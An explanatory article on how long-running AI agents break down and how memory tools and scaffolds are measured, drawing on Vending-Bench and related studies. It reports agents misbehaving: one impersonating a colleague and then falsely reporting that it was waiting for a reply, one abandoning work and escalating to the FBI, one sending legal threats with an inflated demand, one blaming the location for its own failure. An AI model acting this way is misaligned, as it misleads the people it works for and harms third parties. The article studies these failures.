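# Do memory tools and structured scaffolds keep AI agents coherent for longer? The evidence from simulated businesses, a real shop and long game runs

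## What a scaffold is and how long-running agents break down

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop, in which it chooses an action, sees the result and chooses again. Companies use agents to fix software and operate computers, and a few have let them run small shops. Current models handle most single steps of this work easily, but over weeks or thousands of steps, the same agent may quit before the work is done, repeat a failed action for days, try to sell goods that have not arrived, or switch to an unrelated project. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) made the problem well known with a simulated vending-machine business, and developers have since tried to fix it by changing the software around the model.

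That software is the scaffold. The word covers everything that shapes what the model sees and can do: prompts, tools, memory, checks and any other agents it works with. Many sources write "harness" instead, sometimes in a narrower sense. In Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, for instance, the harness is only the loop that calls the model and routes its tool requests.

### The agent loop and the context window

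*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Other agents work in much the same way. The program first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request. It splits this text into tokens (word fragments) and sends them to the model. The model returns either a message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the program carries it out, adds the request and the result to the end of the prompt, and sends the extended prompt to the model. The loop ends when the model replies with a message and no tool call. Developers use the term "ReAct loop" for a bare version of this, in which the model reasons, acts and observes with little else added.

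The model keeps no memory between calls. At step 500 it has only its general training and the text the program sends at that step. If that text doesn't mention an order placed at step 40, the model has no record of it. The simplest design therefore sends the entire history with every call, and the history keeps growing.

The prompt can't grow forever, because every model has a context window, the maximum number of input and output tokens it can handle in one call. Suppose each step adds 500 tokens, a few paragraphs of text. A window of 200,000 tokens is then full after 400 steps, and a job of 1,000 steps would need a prompt of 500,000 tokens by the end. Because the program resends the history at every step, the model would have processed about 250 million tokens in total (500 × (1 + 2 + … + 1,000)). Prompt caching avoids much of that computation by reusing the results for the unchanged beginning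 of the prompt, but the cached tokens still take up space in the window.

Bigger context windows help less than one might hope. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes "context rot", in which a model recalls the contents of its window less accurately as the number of tokens grows. This is partly because a transformer, the design behind most language models, relates every token to every other, so n tokens make n² pairs to keep track of. Models have also had less practice with long texts, which are less common in training data than short ones. Processing more pairs also costs more money. The newsletter Understanding AI estimates that a session with ten times as many tokens takes about a hundred times the computing power.

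On a long job, older events have to leave the context window, and the scaffold determines how. It can drop them and keep only the latest history. It can also replace them with a shorter summary, which is called context summarization or, by many developers, compaction. Codex does this automatically once the token count passes a threshold. A lighter option, which Anthropic calls tool-result clearing, removes old tool output that the agent could fetch again but keeps the record of the call. Or the scaffold can store events outside the window and give the agent a memory tool to write them down, look them up or search them.

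Dropping and summarizing both require guessing what the job will need later. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, imagines an agent that is told on its first day never to call the production database directly. Because the instruction came up only once, it may survive the first summary but be gone by the third, and the agent then calls the database. An unaltered log kept elsewhere would let the agent recover the instruction, but only if something prompts it to look there.

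### What developers change

An agent that runs a vending machine, for example, orders stock by email, sets prices and pays a daily fee. Its developer can make roughly six kinds of changes to the agent.

The simplest scaffold is a place for the agent to store notes. A scratchpad is a free-text file of the agent's own notes. The agent might write "60 cans ordered, due Thursday" on Monday and read the line back on Thursday. A key-value store files each fact under a label, such as a supplier's name. A vector database turns every note into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then returns the notes closest to a query. Du points out that this kind of search finds notes that resemble the query but doesn't track what caused what. Someone who asks "Why did that crash?" needs the crash log from two sessions ago, which may look nothing like the question.

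Developers also have to choose what the agent is reminded of and when, because storing a fact does not put it back in the model's prompt. Some scaffolds leave retrieval to the agent, which sees a stored fact only if it searches for it. Others follow a fixed rule, such as adding the list of undelivered orders to the prompt every morning. Developers can also train the model to manage its own memory by rewarding it for doing the task well.

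Business records are more rigid than notes because the developer fixes their form in advance. For example, a product list can show what each item cost beside its selling price, so the agent can see when it is about to sell at a loss. Ordinary software can often fill in these records from real transactions, which leaves less for the agent to misremember. Anthropic tried such records in Project Vend, a real shop managed by an agent.

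A required check is a step that the agent can't skip, unlike its notes, which it may never open. For example, the program might block the agent from sending a customer a price until it has looked up the item's cost.

Other changes add more agents. A manager agent might have to approve every discount before the shop agent can offer it. A specialist agent might search supplier catalogues in a separate context window and return only a summary, which Anthropic says is often 1,000 to 2,000 tokens long, so that the search doesn't fill the main agent's window. The categories overlap in practice. One Anthropic scaffold for building applications had a planner that expanded a short request into a specification, a generator that wrote the code, and an evaluator that clicked through the running program and graded it. The evaluator was both a specialist agent and a required check, because the work was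 sent back if any grade fell below its minimum.

Finally, some scaffolds rewrite themselves. Du describes two simple cases. In Reflexion, an agent that has failed a task writes a short account of what went wrong, and the program puts it at the top of the prompt for the next attempt. Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, saves each working routine as code and calls it again later. Agents can also edit their own instructions and tools during a run. The vending machine agent, for example, might add a line to its instructions after a week in which it ran out of water.

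### Four forms of breakdown

Breakdown is the point after which an agent no longer pursues its task effectively. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists 88 categories of mistake, but four broad forms of breakdown are enough for judging a scaffold.

**Stopping** means that the agent quits while work remains. For example, it may announce that the business has closed when it still has cash and stock. Rahman and colleagues distinguish declaring a job complete too early from abandoning it without claiming success, but the result is the same for the machine's owner. Any message without a tool call can end the loop. Some scaffolds answer such a message with an automatic reminder to continue, but the agent may then keep replying for the rest of the run without doing anything useful.

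**Looping** is repeating a step that gets the agent nowhere. Backlund and Petersson print a trace in which the model keeps announcing that it is advancing to the next day but never makes the tool call to do so. Repetition alone is weak evidence of a loop, since a good shopkeeper also checks the stock every morning. Rahman and colleagues define a repeated action as rerunning something that has already failed, without any meaningful change. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) has a separate label for an agent that carries on after finishing its task, which rarely arises in a shop because the task has no natural end.

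**Agents sometimes act on a false belief about the state of the world.** For example, an agent tells its helper to load drinks that are still on the delivery truck. Such beliefs can come from an unchecked assumption or a misread result. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent whose command fails for lack of permission, and who then issues further commands that depend on its having worked. Once the error is in the history, the model rereads it at every later step. Drew Breunig calls this "context poisoning" (cited in Willison, *How to Fix Your Context*).

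**Drifting from the goal** means that the agent's actions no longer serve the task, even if each one is competent. For example, the agent researches permits for a second location while the machine stands empty. Drift also includes gradually losing track of a rule. Wang and colleagues describe a shopping agent that starts out filtering for new goods only and, after a long stretch of browsing, puts a refurbished item in the cart.

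One form of breakdown can lead to another. An agent that gets a delivery date wrong may think the delivery has gone missing, fall into a loop of emailing the supplier every day, and then declare that the business has failed. Anyone who looks only at the end of that run will classify the failure as stopping, and might try to fix that instead of the mistake about the date.

### What storage can and cannot repair

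Du writes the loop with memory as a pair of equations:

aₜ = π(xₜ, R(Mₜ, xₜ), gₜ)

Mₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ, xₜ, aₜ, oₜ, rₜ)

At each step *t*, the model π produces an action *a* from the current input *x*, the current goals *g* and whatever the read function *R* retrieves from the memory *M*. The update function *U* then computes the next memory state from the old one, the input, the action, the feedback *o* and any reward *r*, so an action based on memory also affects what is stored next.

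When an agent forgets an order because the text that mentioned it has left the context window, a stored note can bring the information back. For this to work, the agent must write the note, the note must still be true, *R* must return it on the right morning, and the model must then act on it. A scaffold that adds a large database but relies on the agent to think of searching it handles only some of these steps.

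A memory tool can make a mistaken belief last longer. Suppose the agent misreads one delivery date and writes down that a certain supplier never delivers. It stops ordering there, so it never sees evidence that the note is wrong. The note can last as long as the business does, whereas the error might otherwise have dropped out of the context window in a few days. Du describes the same problem for an agent that wrongly concludes that some piece of software always fails, and notes that the damage grows with the agent's lifetime. One proposed safeguard requires the agent to cite specific past events for every lesson it stores. A person can then check the lesson against those events, although the events may themselves be unusual. Notes that were true when written can also become outdated, like the address of a customer who has moved.

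An agent can ignore an instruction that is still in its context window, as the shopping agent does with its rule to buy only new goods. Wang and colleagues distinguish this from losing early observations that have dropped out of the window. Saving another copy of an ignored instruction to a file seems unlikely to help much. Repeating the rule just before the purchase might help, and a check that blocks refurbished items doesn't depend on the model's attention.

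A log of failed attempts could end a loop if the agent reads it and changes course, but Rahman and colleagues' codebook has an entry, "failed to adapt", for agents that recognize trouble and carry on as before. A program that refuses the fifth identical call in a row doesn't depend on the model to change course.

Stored notes help least when an agent has stopped, because it won't read them until something restarts it. The context window itself may cause the stop. Anthropic's engineers found that some models begin to wrap up their work as they approach what they treat as the window's limit, which the engineers call "context anxiety". This behavior can persist even after the history is summarized in place. The engineers' solution was to clear the window and start a new agent with a handoff file, so the new agent depends on what the old one wrote there.

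### Delayed breakdown, moved breakdown and output gain

Each of these changes may have delayed breakdown, shifted it elsewhere, or only raised output before it came. Suppose the vending agent earns $20 a day and breaks down on day 100 with $2,000. Its developer adds a memory tool, and the next version ends with $4,000. That balance could have come about in two ways. If the agent kept earning $20 a day until day 200 and nothing else got worse, the tool delayed breakdown. If it found a cheaper supplier, earned $40 a day and still broke down on day 100, the tool only raised output.

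A breakdown that has moved to another part of the system is harder to spot, because the original fault is gone. For example, the shop agent might stop giving away stock at a loss because a manager now reviews every discount, but the manager approves whatever it sees. Anthropic's engineers saw something similar in early versions of their evaluator, which found real faults in the generator's work, concluded that they were minor, and approved the work anyway.

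An output gain is still worth having, and it may be all the owner needs for a 90-day job. But if the owner starts the agent in January and plans to check on it again in July, the version that earns $40 a day will have broken down by mid-April.

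## How to measure whether breakdown was delayed or only moved

Any comparison of final balances in April would favor the agent that earned $40 a day, even though it broke down in the middle of that month. To find out whether a change to the scaffold delayed breakdown, a developer has to know when each run broke down, what it had produced by then, and what else went wrong. The developer defines breakdown before the run, chooses a measure, holds the model, prompt and budget fixed, changes one component, and repeats the runs. If a failure disappears, the developer then checks whether it now occurs elsewhere.

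### Defining breakdown before the run

Breakdown has to be defined before anyone reads the logs, because a reader can usually find a reason to date it early for the old version and late for the new one. For the vending machine, a program could date breakdown, without any human judgment, to the first day of a 14-day stretch in which the agent has cash or stock but doesn't order, restock or change a price.

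The rule also has to cover recoveries. In one run that Backlund and Petersson describe, Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote at message 245 that its business had failed. More than 800 messages later, it noticed that a delivery had arrived, restocked the machine and made some sales. The rule determines whether that run counts as a breakdown at message 245 or a long lapse. It also has to settle whether bankruptcy counts as a breakdown. Vending-Bench ends a run when the agent can't pay its fee for ten days in a row, which can happen to a sensible agent that has bad luck.

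Another choice is whether to date breakdown from the original mistake or from the visible symptom. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, borrow three terms from engineering: a fault is a possible cause, an error is the wrong state that results, and a failure occurs when the system does not deliver what it was supposed to. They had a language model read 95 failed runs and mark where the first fault entered. The median was 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between fault and symptom was 67% of the run. In one case, an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for information. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply, which a rule that looks for crashes or gibberish would not detect.

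The method partly creates this gap, since it defines the symptom as the final wrong answer or the end of the run. Most of these runs were also short, at a few dozen steps or fewer. Raters can disagree about where a fault begins. In 37 of 88 runs, the model's date was earlier than the step human labelers had marked as decisive. It makes sense to record both dates where possible, and to hide from raters which version of the scaffold produced the run they are reading.

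### Five measures and what each one misses

**Time until activity stops** is the most direct measure. Backlund and Petersson count the days until the machine stops selling, and also report that number as a percentage of the run. But sales lag behind the agent's work. A full machine keeps selling for days after the agent has quit, while an agent waiting for a late delivery may sell nothing despite doing everything right. An agent that sells every can at a loss also counts as active. Vending-Bench runs also stop after 2,000 messages rather than a fixed number of days, so an agent that spends ten extra messages a day on its notes will cover fewer days even if it never breaks down.

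Shi, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *MerchantBench*, a year-long simulation of an online store, use the **sustained window rate**. Their agent gets a decision window every 12 simulated hours, so a 30-day period has 60 of them. The rate is the share of windows with at least one tool call during the least active 30 days of the run:

SWR = minimum over all s of (aₛ + aₛ₊₁ + … + aₛ₊₅₉) / 60

Here aⱼ is 1 if the agent made a tool call in window j, and 0 if it didn't. Suppose an agent works in every window of the year except for 15 days in March. It was active in 700 of 730 windows, or 96%, but its sustained window rate is only 50%. The rate is therefore useful for finding a slump that an annual average would hide. But it doesn't measure whether the activity was useful. A rule-based script scored 100%, and an agent can make plenty of tool calls while it drifts from the goal. The rate is also the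 same whether the slump comes in March or December, and an agent that does all its work in one sensible visit a day scores 50% too.

Researchers who test agents on games often count **milestones per action or per dollar**. *SpeedrunBench* (2026) records how many frames of Pokémon Blue go by before an agent reaches points such as the first gym badge. Three models reached the badge, after 160,021, 283,474 and 477,140 frames, against about 40,000 for the human record. A score that recorded only whether an agent got the badge would rate all three the same. But reaching it faster only shows higher output. To look for breakdown in the same data, researchers have to plot milestones against actions and see where the line goes flat, as it did for a fourth model, Kimi K3, which stalled well before the badge. Even a flat line is ambiguous, because milestones are unevenly spaced and an agent may need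 many sensible actions to get from one to the next. Milestones per dollar also go up whenever the provider cuts its prices.

**Partial-credit scores** separate agents that fail a task after doing most of it from agents that barely start. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, divide each task into subtasks with weights wᵢ that add up to 1, and define the score as

GDS = Σ wᵢcᵢ

where cᵢ is 1 if the agent completed subtask i correctly and 0 otherwise. (GDS stands for "graceful degradation score".) One of their coding tasks gives 0.25 for finding out why a program makes too many database queries, 0.35 for a fix, 0.20 for keeping the data intact and 0.20 for passing the tests. An agent that does only the first two gets 0.60.

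The weights in a partial-credit score are a judgment call. *AgenticSTS* (Cheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), whose agents play the card game Slay the Spire 2, gives 100 points for a win. A lost game earns points equal to the number of the floor the agent reached, plus 52/3 points for each boss it beat. The paper varies the 52/3 by 10% in each direction to test whether its comparisons hold up, which is a good check for any score of this kind. A harder problem is that partial credit doesn't show when progress stopped. An agent that finished 60% of a task and then looped for 500 steps gets the same score as one that reached 60% and was still making progress when time ran out.

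Khanal and colleagues also try to date breakdown from the pattern of tool calls alone, with what they call the **meltdown onset point**. At each step t, their program looks at the last w tool calls and works out the share pᵢ that went to each tool. It then calculates the entropy of those shares, in bits:

H(t) = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Entropy is zero if every call went to the same tool, and highest if every call went to a different one. Meltdown onset is the first step t* at which both of these conditions hold:

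H(t*) > θ  and  H(t*) − H(t* − w) > δ

The first condition requires the recent calls to be scattered, and the second requires them to be more scattered than they were w steps earlier. Khanal and colleagues set w to 5 calls, θ to 1.711 bits and δ to 0.

In a window of five calls, five different tools give an entropy of 2.32 bits and four give 1.92, but three give at most 1.52, which is below the threshold. The detector therefore fires the first time an agent uses at least four different tools in five calls, provided that the previous five calls were less varied. This second condition was meant to detect a sudden spike, but because δ is zero, any increase satisfies it.

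So the measure detects scattered behavior, which can be fine. A vending agent that checks its email, checks its balance, looks up a supplier, sends an order and restocks the machine is working productively, but those five different tool calls would set off the detector if the agent had spent the previous evening mostly reading email. The detector misses an agent that calls "wait for next day" five times, because the entropy is zero, and it also misses one that repeats the same failed order for weeks. An agent that only writes messages adds no tool calls to the window. Khanal and colleagues write that repeating one tool with small variations can push entropy over the threshold, but by their formula such repetition lowers entropy. The detector never flagged Llama 3.1 8B on the longest tasks, though that model completed fewer than a tenth of them.

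Loops need a separate detector. Khanal and colleagues' program aborts a run if the agent makes the same call with the same arguments three times within six steps. A detector for a shop would need an exception for waiting, since a good agent may also wait several days for a delivery. For the vending machine, a reasonable minimum is to record the date of the last useful action, the profit per day up to that date, and the number of repeated failed calls.

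### Changing one component and holding the rest fixed

An ablation removes one component and reruns the same test with everything else unchanged. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, lists what has to stay the same, including the model version, its sampling settings, the exact prompts, the tasks, the tools and their permissions, and the grading software. *MedicalHarness* (2026), which compares entire scaffolds, also fixes the context window, the deadline and the random seeds, and counts a scaffold's extra model calls against the run's budget. In a simulated business, the simulator has to stay the same too. GPT-4o writes the suppliers' emails in Vending-Bench, so an update to GPT-4o could change an agent's results even if the agent itself is unchanged.

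The prompt can't stay completely fixed, because an agent needs instructions for a new tool. Those instructions are best treated as part of the component. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) does this for planning. The version without planning lacks the planning tool, the instructions for it, the reminders and the inserted plan, but keeps the same loop, actions and context management.

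This leaves the two versions with prompts of different lengths, and the extra text might itself affect the results. Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026) controlled for this in *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* In simulated customer-service tasks, they gave some agents a plan written for the task and gave others the same number of words from the store's policy, in shuffled order. Agents with real plans succeeded 7.2 percentage points more often (90% interval 1.2 to 13.4), so the content of the plans seems to have helped, not just the longer prompt. A developer could test stored notes against shuffled notes in the same way.

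For memory, Jarmak recommends comparing at least three versions: one with the memory system, one with no memory, and one that gets the raw log of earlier work. If the raw log does just as well as the memory system, past information helps, but the system's way of condensing it adds nothing. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) adds a version that has the memory scaffold but no learned content. With GPT-OSS-20B, the bare agent scored 45.4% and the empty scaffold 50.6%, a difference that could be noise. The learned content added another 10.2 points, a measurable gain, but the other three models showed no measurable gain from it.

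The logs should also show whether the agent used the component. Jarmak describes a candidate task on which an agent worked for 41 turns without calling the tool under test. The outcome of such a task isn't evidence for or against the tool.

### Other explanations for a better result

Developers who improve a working business rarely run ablations. If they switch to a newer model in the same week that they add a customer database, they can't tell which one helped unless they also run the new model with the old scaffold. If they make several scaffold changes at once, they can measure only the combined effect. Removing the changes one at a time helps only partly, because some work only in combination. In Jarmak's example, a search tool may help only as long as a summarizer shortens its results.

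Users change as well. Customers who spent the first month talking the agent into discounts may be bored of it by the third, which would shrink the losses whatever the developer does. The developer could control for this by running both versions during the same weeks or by replaying the same recorded requests to each, although recorded customers can't respond to what the new version does.

Extra compute is the easiest confound to overlook. A manager agent adds model calls, and more calls may help even if the manager is useless. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of two independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)², which turns 50% into 75%. Real attempts are less independent than that, but the effect can still be large. Jarmak therefore recommends including a version that simply retries after a failure the deployed system could detect. Long runs often allow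 no second attempt, so the fairest comparison there is to let the old scaffold use the same number of extra tokens, for example to reread its own orders.

### Runs that end while the agent is still working

Backlund and Petersson had one person play Vending-Bench for five hours. The person was still selling when the session ended after 67 simulated days, so the true time to breakdown is at least 67 days and might be far longer. Their results nonetheless list the human's sales as stopping after 67 days, behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 102, o3-mini at 86 and GPT-4o mini at 71.

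Statisticians call a run censored if it ends before the agent breaks down, so that it gives only a lower bound on the time to breakdown. Suppose that an agent breaks down on days 40, 80 and 120 in three runs, and is still working on day 365 in two more. Leaving out the two censored runs gives an average of 80 days, which ignores the longest runs. Treating day 365 as their breakdown gives 194 days, which is still too low. The standard solution is a Kaplan–Meier curve, which shows the estimated share of runs still working on each day. At each breakdown, the share is multiplied by the fraction of runs still under observation that did not break down. Here it drops to 80% on day 40, 60% on day 80 and 40% on day 120, then stays there until the data end on day 365.

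The figure of 194 days is correct as the average number of days worked during the first 365, which is called the restricted mean survival time. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) applied both methods to 84,540 runs of a game in which an agent could take a small reward at any of 20 steps or hold out for a larger one. About 82% of the runs were censored because the agent held out to the end, and the restricted mean was 16.5 steps.

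These methods assume that runs that were cut off were no closer to breakdown than the runs that continued. That often isn't true of agents. Khanal and colleagues' program stops a run once it has used 120,000 input tokens, and a confused agent is more likely to reach that limit. Counting such a run as "still working when last seen" would make the agent look better than it is. In one of their early trials, three models on free accounts also ran out of their daily quota after the short tasks but before the long ones, which inflated their scores by up to 15%.

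### How many runs it takes

In an invented example, an agent has a 1% chance of breaking down each day, whatever happened before, so the chance that it is still working after n days is 0.99ⁿ. Its median time to breakdown is about 69 days, and it has a 2.6% chance of lasting 365 days. If a memory tool cuts the daily risk to 0.5%, the median doubles to about 138 days and the chance of lasting the year rises to 16%.

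The developer tests the better agent with five year-long runs. Each run has a 16% chance of lasting the year, so the chance that none does is (1 − 0.16)⁵, or about 42%. In that case, if the test is whether any run survives, a tool that doubles the time to breakdown will look like a failure.

Recording when each run breaks down is more informative than counting survivors, but five runs are still very few. If the developer ran each version five times and followed every run until it broke down, the worse agent would have the longer average time to breakdown about one time in seven. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level, the developer would need about 33 breakdowns per version, or some 35 to 40 runs of each, with each run lasting a year. A Vending-Bench run used around 25 million tokens, so 40 runs of even that length would use a billion, which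 helps explain why so many experiments stop at five.

Published results show the same problem. Cheng and colleagues' agent won 3 of 10 games without a library of strategy notes and 6 of 10 with one. If the notes made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 37% of the time. Jarmak once measured a lead of 0.054 for one coding setup over another, but the lead fell to 0.0035 when she reran each setup three times. She advises deciding, before the first run, the smallest difference worth acting on, and calculating the number of runs from that. Giving both versions the same tasks and random conditions, and comparing them pair by pair, somewhat reduces the number of runs needed.

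The invented agent faces the same risk every day, but real agents may not. In 2025 Toby Ord proposed that agents have a roughly constant risk of failure, and so a half-life. He dropped the idea in 2026 after new analyses seemed to show the risk falling as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that those analyses can't settle whether it does. For example, half of all simulated shops might be easy, with a daily risk of 0.5%, and half hard, with a risk of 2%. After 100 days, 61% of the agents in easy shops would still be working, but only 13% of those in hard shops. Because most survivors would be in easy shops, their average daily risk would be about 0.77%, down from 1.25% for all agents at the start, even though the risk in each shop never changed.

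Zhao proposes running the same task repeatedly. If the risk is constant, an agent is as likely to get through a task twice as to get through one task twice as long. If the risk rises during a run, the agent is more likely to get through the two short runs than the long one. Zhao applied this test to data from METR, an organization that measures how long a task AI agents can complete. For five leading models in one set of data, the results point toward rising risk, but in a later set they depend on how METR obtained the human completion times. Tasks that are harder or easier than their length suggests could also produce this pattern. It is safer for developers to plot the whole survival curve than to reduce it to one daily rate, because a tool that prevents mistakes in the first week could have the same average effect as one that prevents them in the sixth month, even though the two suit different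 jobs.

### Looking for the missing failure

Once both versions have dated breakdowns, total output can be split in two:

total output = output per day while working × days worked

If only the first factor went up, the change was an output gain. Breakdown was delayed only if the new version's survival curve stays above the old one's by more than chance would explain and nothing else got correspondingly worse. Breakdown moved if the failure the developer was targeting became rarer but another became more common, or if the same failure turned up in a different component. An output gain and a delay can also happen together.

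To check whether breakdown has only moved, researchers need to count every kind of failure in both versions of the agent, using the same list. Wang and colleagues had people label some failures and checked that the labelers agreed before letting a language model label the rest. The counts should be per day of work rather than per run, because an agent that makes 8 loss-making sales in 200 days is no more careless than one that makes 4 in 100 days.

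One check in Zhang and colleagues' experiment is a good example of what to count. After an agent finished a customer-service task, a second call to the same model read the last few messages and accepted or rejected the result. It rejected 83 of 137 wrong results (61%), and the share of runs that ended with an accepted wrong result fell from 57% to 21%. It also rejected 16 of 92 correct results (17%). The check came too late to make any task succeed or to reverse a refund that the agent had wrongly issued. Staff would now have to deal with the 99 rejected cases, so part of the failure had moved from the customer to them.

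That can be a very good trade if an accepted mistake is expensive. Zhang and colleagues estimate the net value of a scaffold change as

V × (increase in success rate) + L × (decrease in accepted wrong results) − added running cost

where V is the value of a success and L is the loss from an accepted mistake. Their formula counts a correct result as a success even if the check then rejects it, so a developer should also subtract the cost of handling those.

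The breakdown may also have moved into the scaffold's own software. Wang, Wen and colleagues scanned 58 failed runs of one multi-agent system and found that in 26 of them, a content filter had shut down the coordinating agent. The program then issued a final answer that no agent had written, and the benchmark's labels mostly listed some other agent as the cause. Finally, the test may be too short. If the old version usually broke down around day 70 and the developer stops every run at day 90, a tool that postpones the same breakdown to day 100 will appear to have prevented it.

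## Notes, scratchpads and searchable databases

The simplest change to an agent's scaffold is to add a place to keep notes. Vending-Bench, which Andon Labs published in February 2025, gave every agent three such places, and the agents still broke down. No agent was tested without them, so we can't tell whether the notes delayed the breakdowns. Later experiments compared the same models with and without a memory tool, and the results conflict.

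### A vending machine with three kinds of memory

The agent in Vending-Bench starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for a machine with twelve slots, half for small items and half for large ones. It finds wholesalers with a search engine and orders from them by email. The wholesalers are real companies, and GPT-4o writes their replies using information about them from the web. The goods arrive a few days later, and the agent gets another email when they are in storage. The agent can't touch the machine, so it sends written instructions to a sub-agent, which loads the slots, collects the cash and sets the prices. Most actions move the clock forward five minutes to five hours, and every morning the agent gets a list of what sold.

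A formula sets how much customers buy. Each product has a base level of sales and a reference price, and sales drop when the agent charges more than that price. Sales also depend on the weekday, the month and the weather, and offering too many different products can cut them by up to half. The main score is the agent's net worth at the end, which is the total of its cash, the money still in the machine and the unsold stock at its wholesale price.

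At each step the model sees only the latest 30,000 tokens of history. To keep access to anything older, the agent has to save it in a scratchpad, a key-value store or a vector database. None of the three has a size limit, and the agent has to call a tool to read what it saved. Backlund and Petersson planned five runs for each of nine models.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average net worth of $2,218, followed by o3-mini at $907. The one human player finished with $844. But Sonnet increased its net worth in only three of its five runs, and in its worst run it sold nothing. GPT-4o lost money on average, ending with $335.

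### From a delivery date to the FBI

Most of the failures began in the same way. A supplier confirmed an order and gave an expected delivery date. On the morning of that day, the agent assumed the goods had arrived and told the sub-agent to load them. The delivery might not come until later in the day, so the sub-agent reported that the items weren't in storage. A person would check again in the evening, but the agents tended to treat the error as a serious fault and try to solve it.

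Sonnet's shortest run, which lasted about 18 simulated days, is the best-known example. The agent also mistakenly believed that ten days without sales would end the business, when the rule is ten days of unpaid fees. By message 190 it was searching for emergency contacts. It then wrote to an executive team that didn't exist, and at message 245 it announced that the business was closing. The $2 fee kept coming out of its account, which the agent took for theft, and at message 359 it reported an "ongoing automated cyber financial crime" to the FBI. It replied to automatic reminders to continue by saying that the business was dead and that this was now a matter for law enforcement, though by its own count it still had $476 of its original $500.

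Claude 3.5 Haiku checked for a delivery once, before it had arrived, and concluded that the supplier had taken the money and sent nothing. It wrote to the supplier every day threatening legal action, at first with 30 days' notice and eventually with one second's. It demanded $30,926.50 over an order worth $272.50. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it was down to its last few dollars when it still had about half its starting money. In another Sonnet run, the agent failed to stock the machine properly but blamed the location for its poor sales.

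Notes would have helped little with this kind of mistake. The agent remembered placing the order and knew the date, but it drew the wrong conclusion from it. A note reading "delivery due on the 12th" would have led it to the same conclusion. A lesson such as "deliveries can come after the morning, so wait for the email" would have been useful, but the agent could write that only after it had understood the mistake. A note could have helped in the runs that went wrong because the agent forgot an order.

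### The memory evidence from Vending-Bench

In one experiment, Backlund and Petersson ran GPT-4o mini with 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens of history, five times each, and the agents that saw more history did worse. The three versions did not differ significantly in how often they used the memory tools, although an agent that forgets everything older than 10,000 tokens might be expected to take more notes. The ranking is uncertain because GPT-4o mini's results varied so much. With the standard 30,000 tokens, two of its five runs made money and three failed early.

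In the logs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a long summary every day, listing the items sold and the stock left and commenting on whether the day had been good or bad. It never retrieved any of these summaries. Backlund and Petersson suggest that writing them may have helped anyway, just as written reasoning helps a model with a hard problem. But Claude 3.5 Haiku also relied heavily on the scratchpad, and it sold an average of 23 items per run, compared with Sonnet's 1,560. The human player used the scratchpad for suppliers' email addresses and account numbers.

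Backlund and Petersson also tested whether agents break down because the context window fills up. For each model, they compared the average day the 30,000-token window filled with the average day sales stopped. The correlation across the nine models was 0.167, and Sonnet kept selling for 51 days after its window was full. They conclude that a growing prompt can't by itself explain the breakdowns. That seems right, since the prompt stops growing at 30,000 tokens.

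Their abstract goes further and suggests that the breakdowns don't stem from memory limits at all, but these data can't establish that. An agent starts to lose its oldest history once its window is full, and the loss might take weeks to matter. Seven of the nine models stopped selling, on average, after their windows had filled, which could also happen if forgetting were the cause.

The correlation also depends heavily on one model. Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped selling on day 25 but didn't fill its context window until day 111. Those figures may come from a single run, since its average and worst results are identical. Without it, the correlation among the other eight models is about 0.81. That isn't good evidence for forgetting either, because an agent that sends few messages a day takes more days to fill its window and to do anything else, including break down.

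None of these analyses tests whether the memory tools helped, because every version of the agent had all three. The successor benchmark, described in Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, runs for a simulated year and adds adversarial suppliers, but its headline scores also compare models rather than agents with and without the tools.

### The same models with and without a scratchpad

Khanal and colleagues ran the missing comparison, though not in a business. They assembled 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing that would take a person from under five minutes to over two hours. Ten open-weight models (models that anyone can download) attempted each task three times in a plain ReAct loop and three times in the same loop with a scratchpad, producing 23,392 completed runs. The scratchpad version had one extra tool, for adding a note. The program put all the notes into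 the prompt at every step, so the agent did not have to decide to read them.

The table gives the average partial-credit score on the longer half of the tasks, those that would take a person at least 30 minutes.

| Model | Difference | Label given | Plain loop | With scratchpad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | −0.14 | hurts | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 (24B) | −0.13 | hurts | 0.71 | 0.58 |
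| Qwen3 30B | −0.08 | hurts | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Mistral Nemo | −0.06 | hurts | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| GLM-4.5 Air | −0.03 | hurts | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | hurts | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| DeepSeek V3 | −0.03 | neutral | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.02 | neutral | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3 32B | −0.01 | neutral | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 0.00 | neutral | 0.88 | 0.88 |

Khanal and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that memory scaffolds "universally hurt" on long tasks. The scratchpad hurt four models and made little difference to six, if a loss of 0.03 counts as neutral for every model. They label that loss harmful for GLM-4.5 Air and Llama 3.3 70B but neutral for DeepSeek V3.

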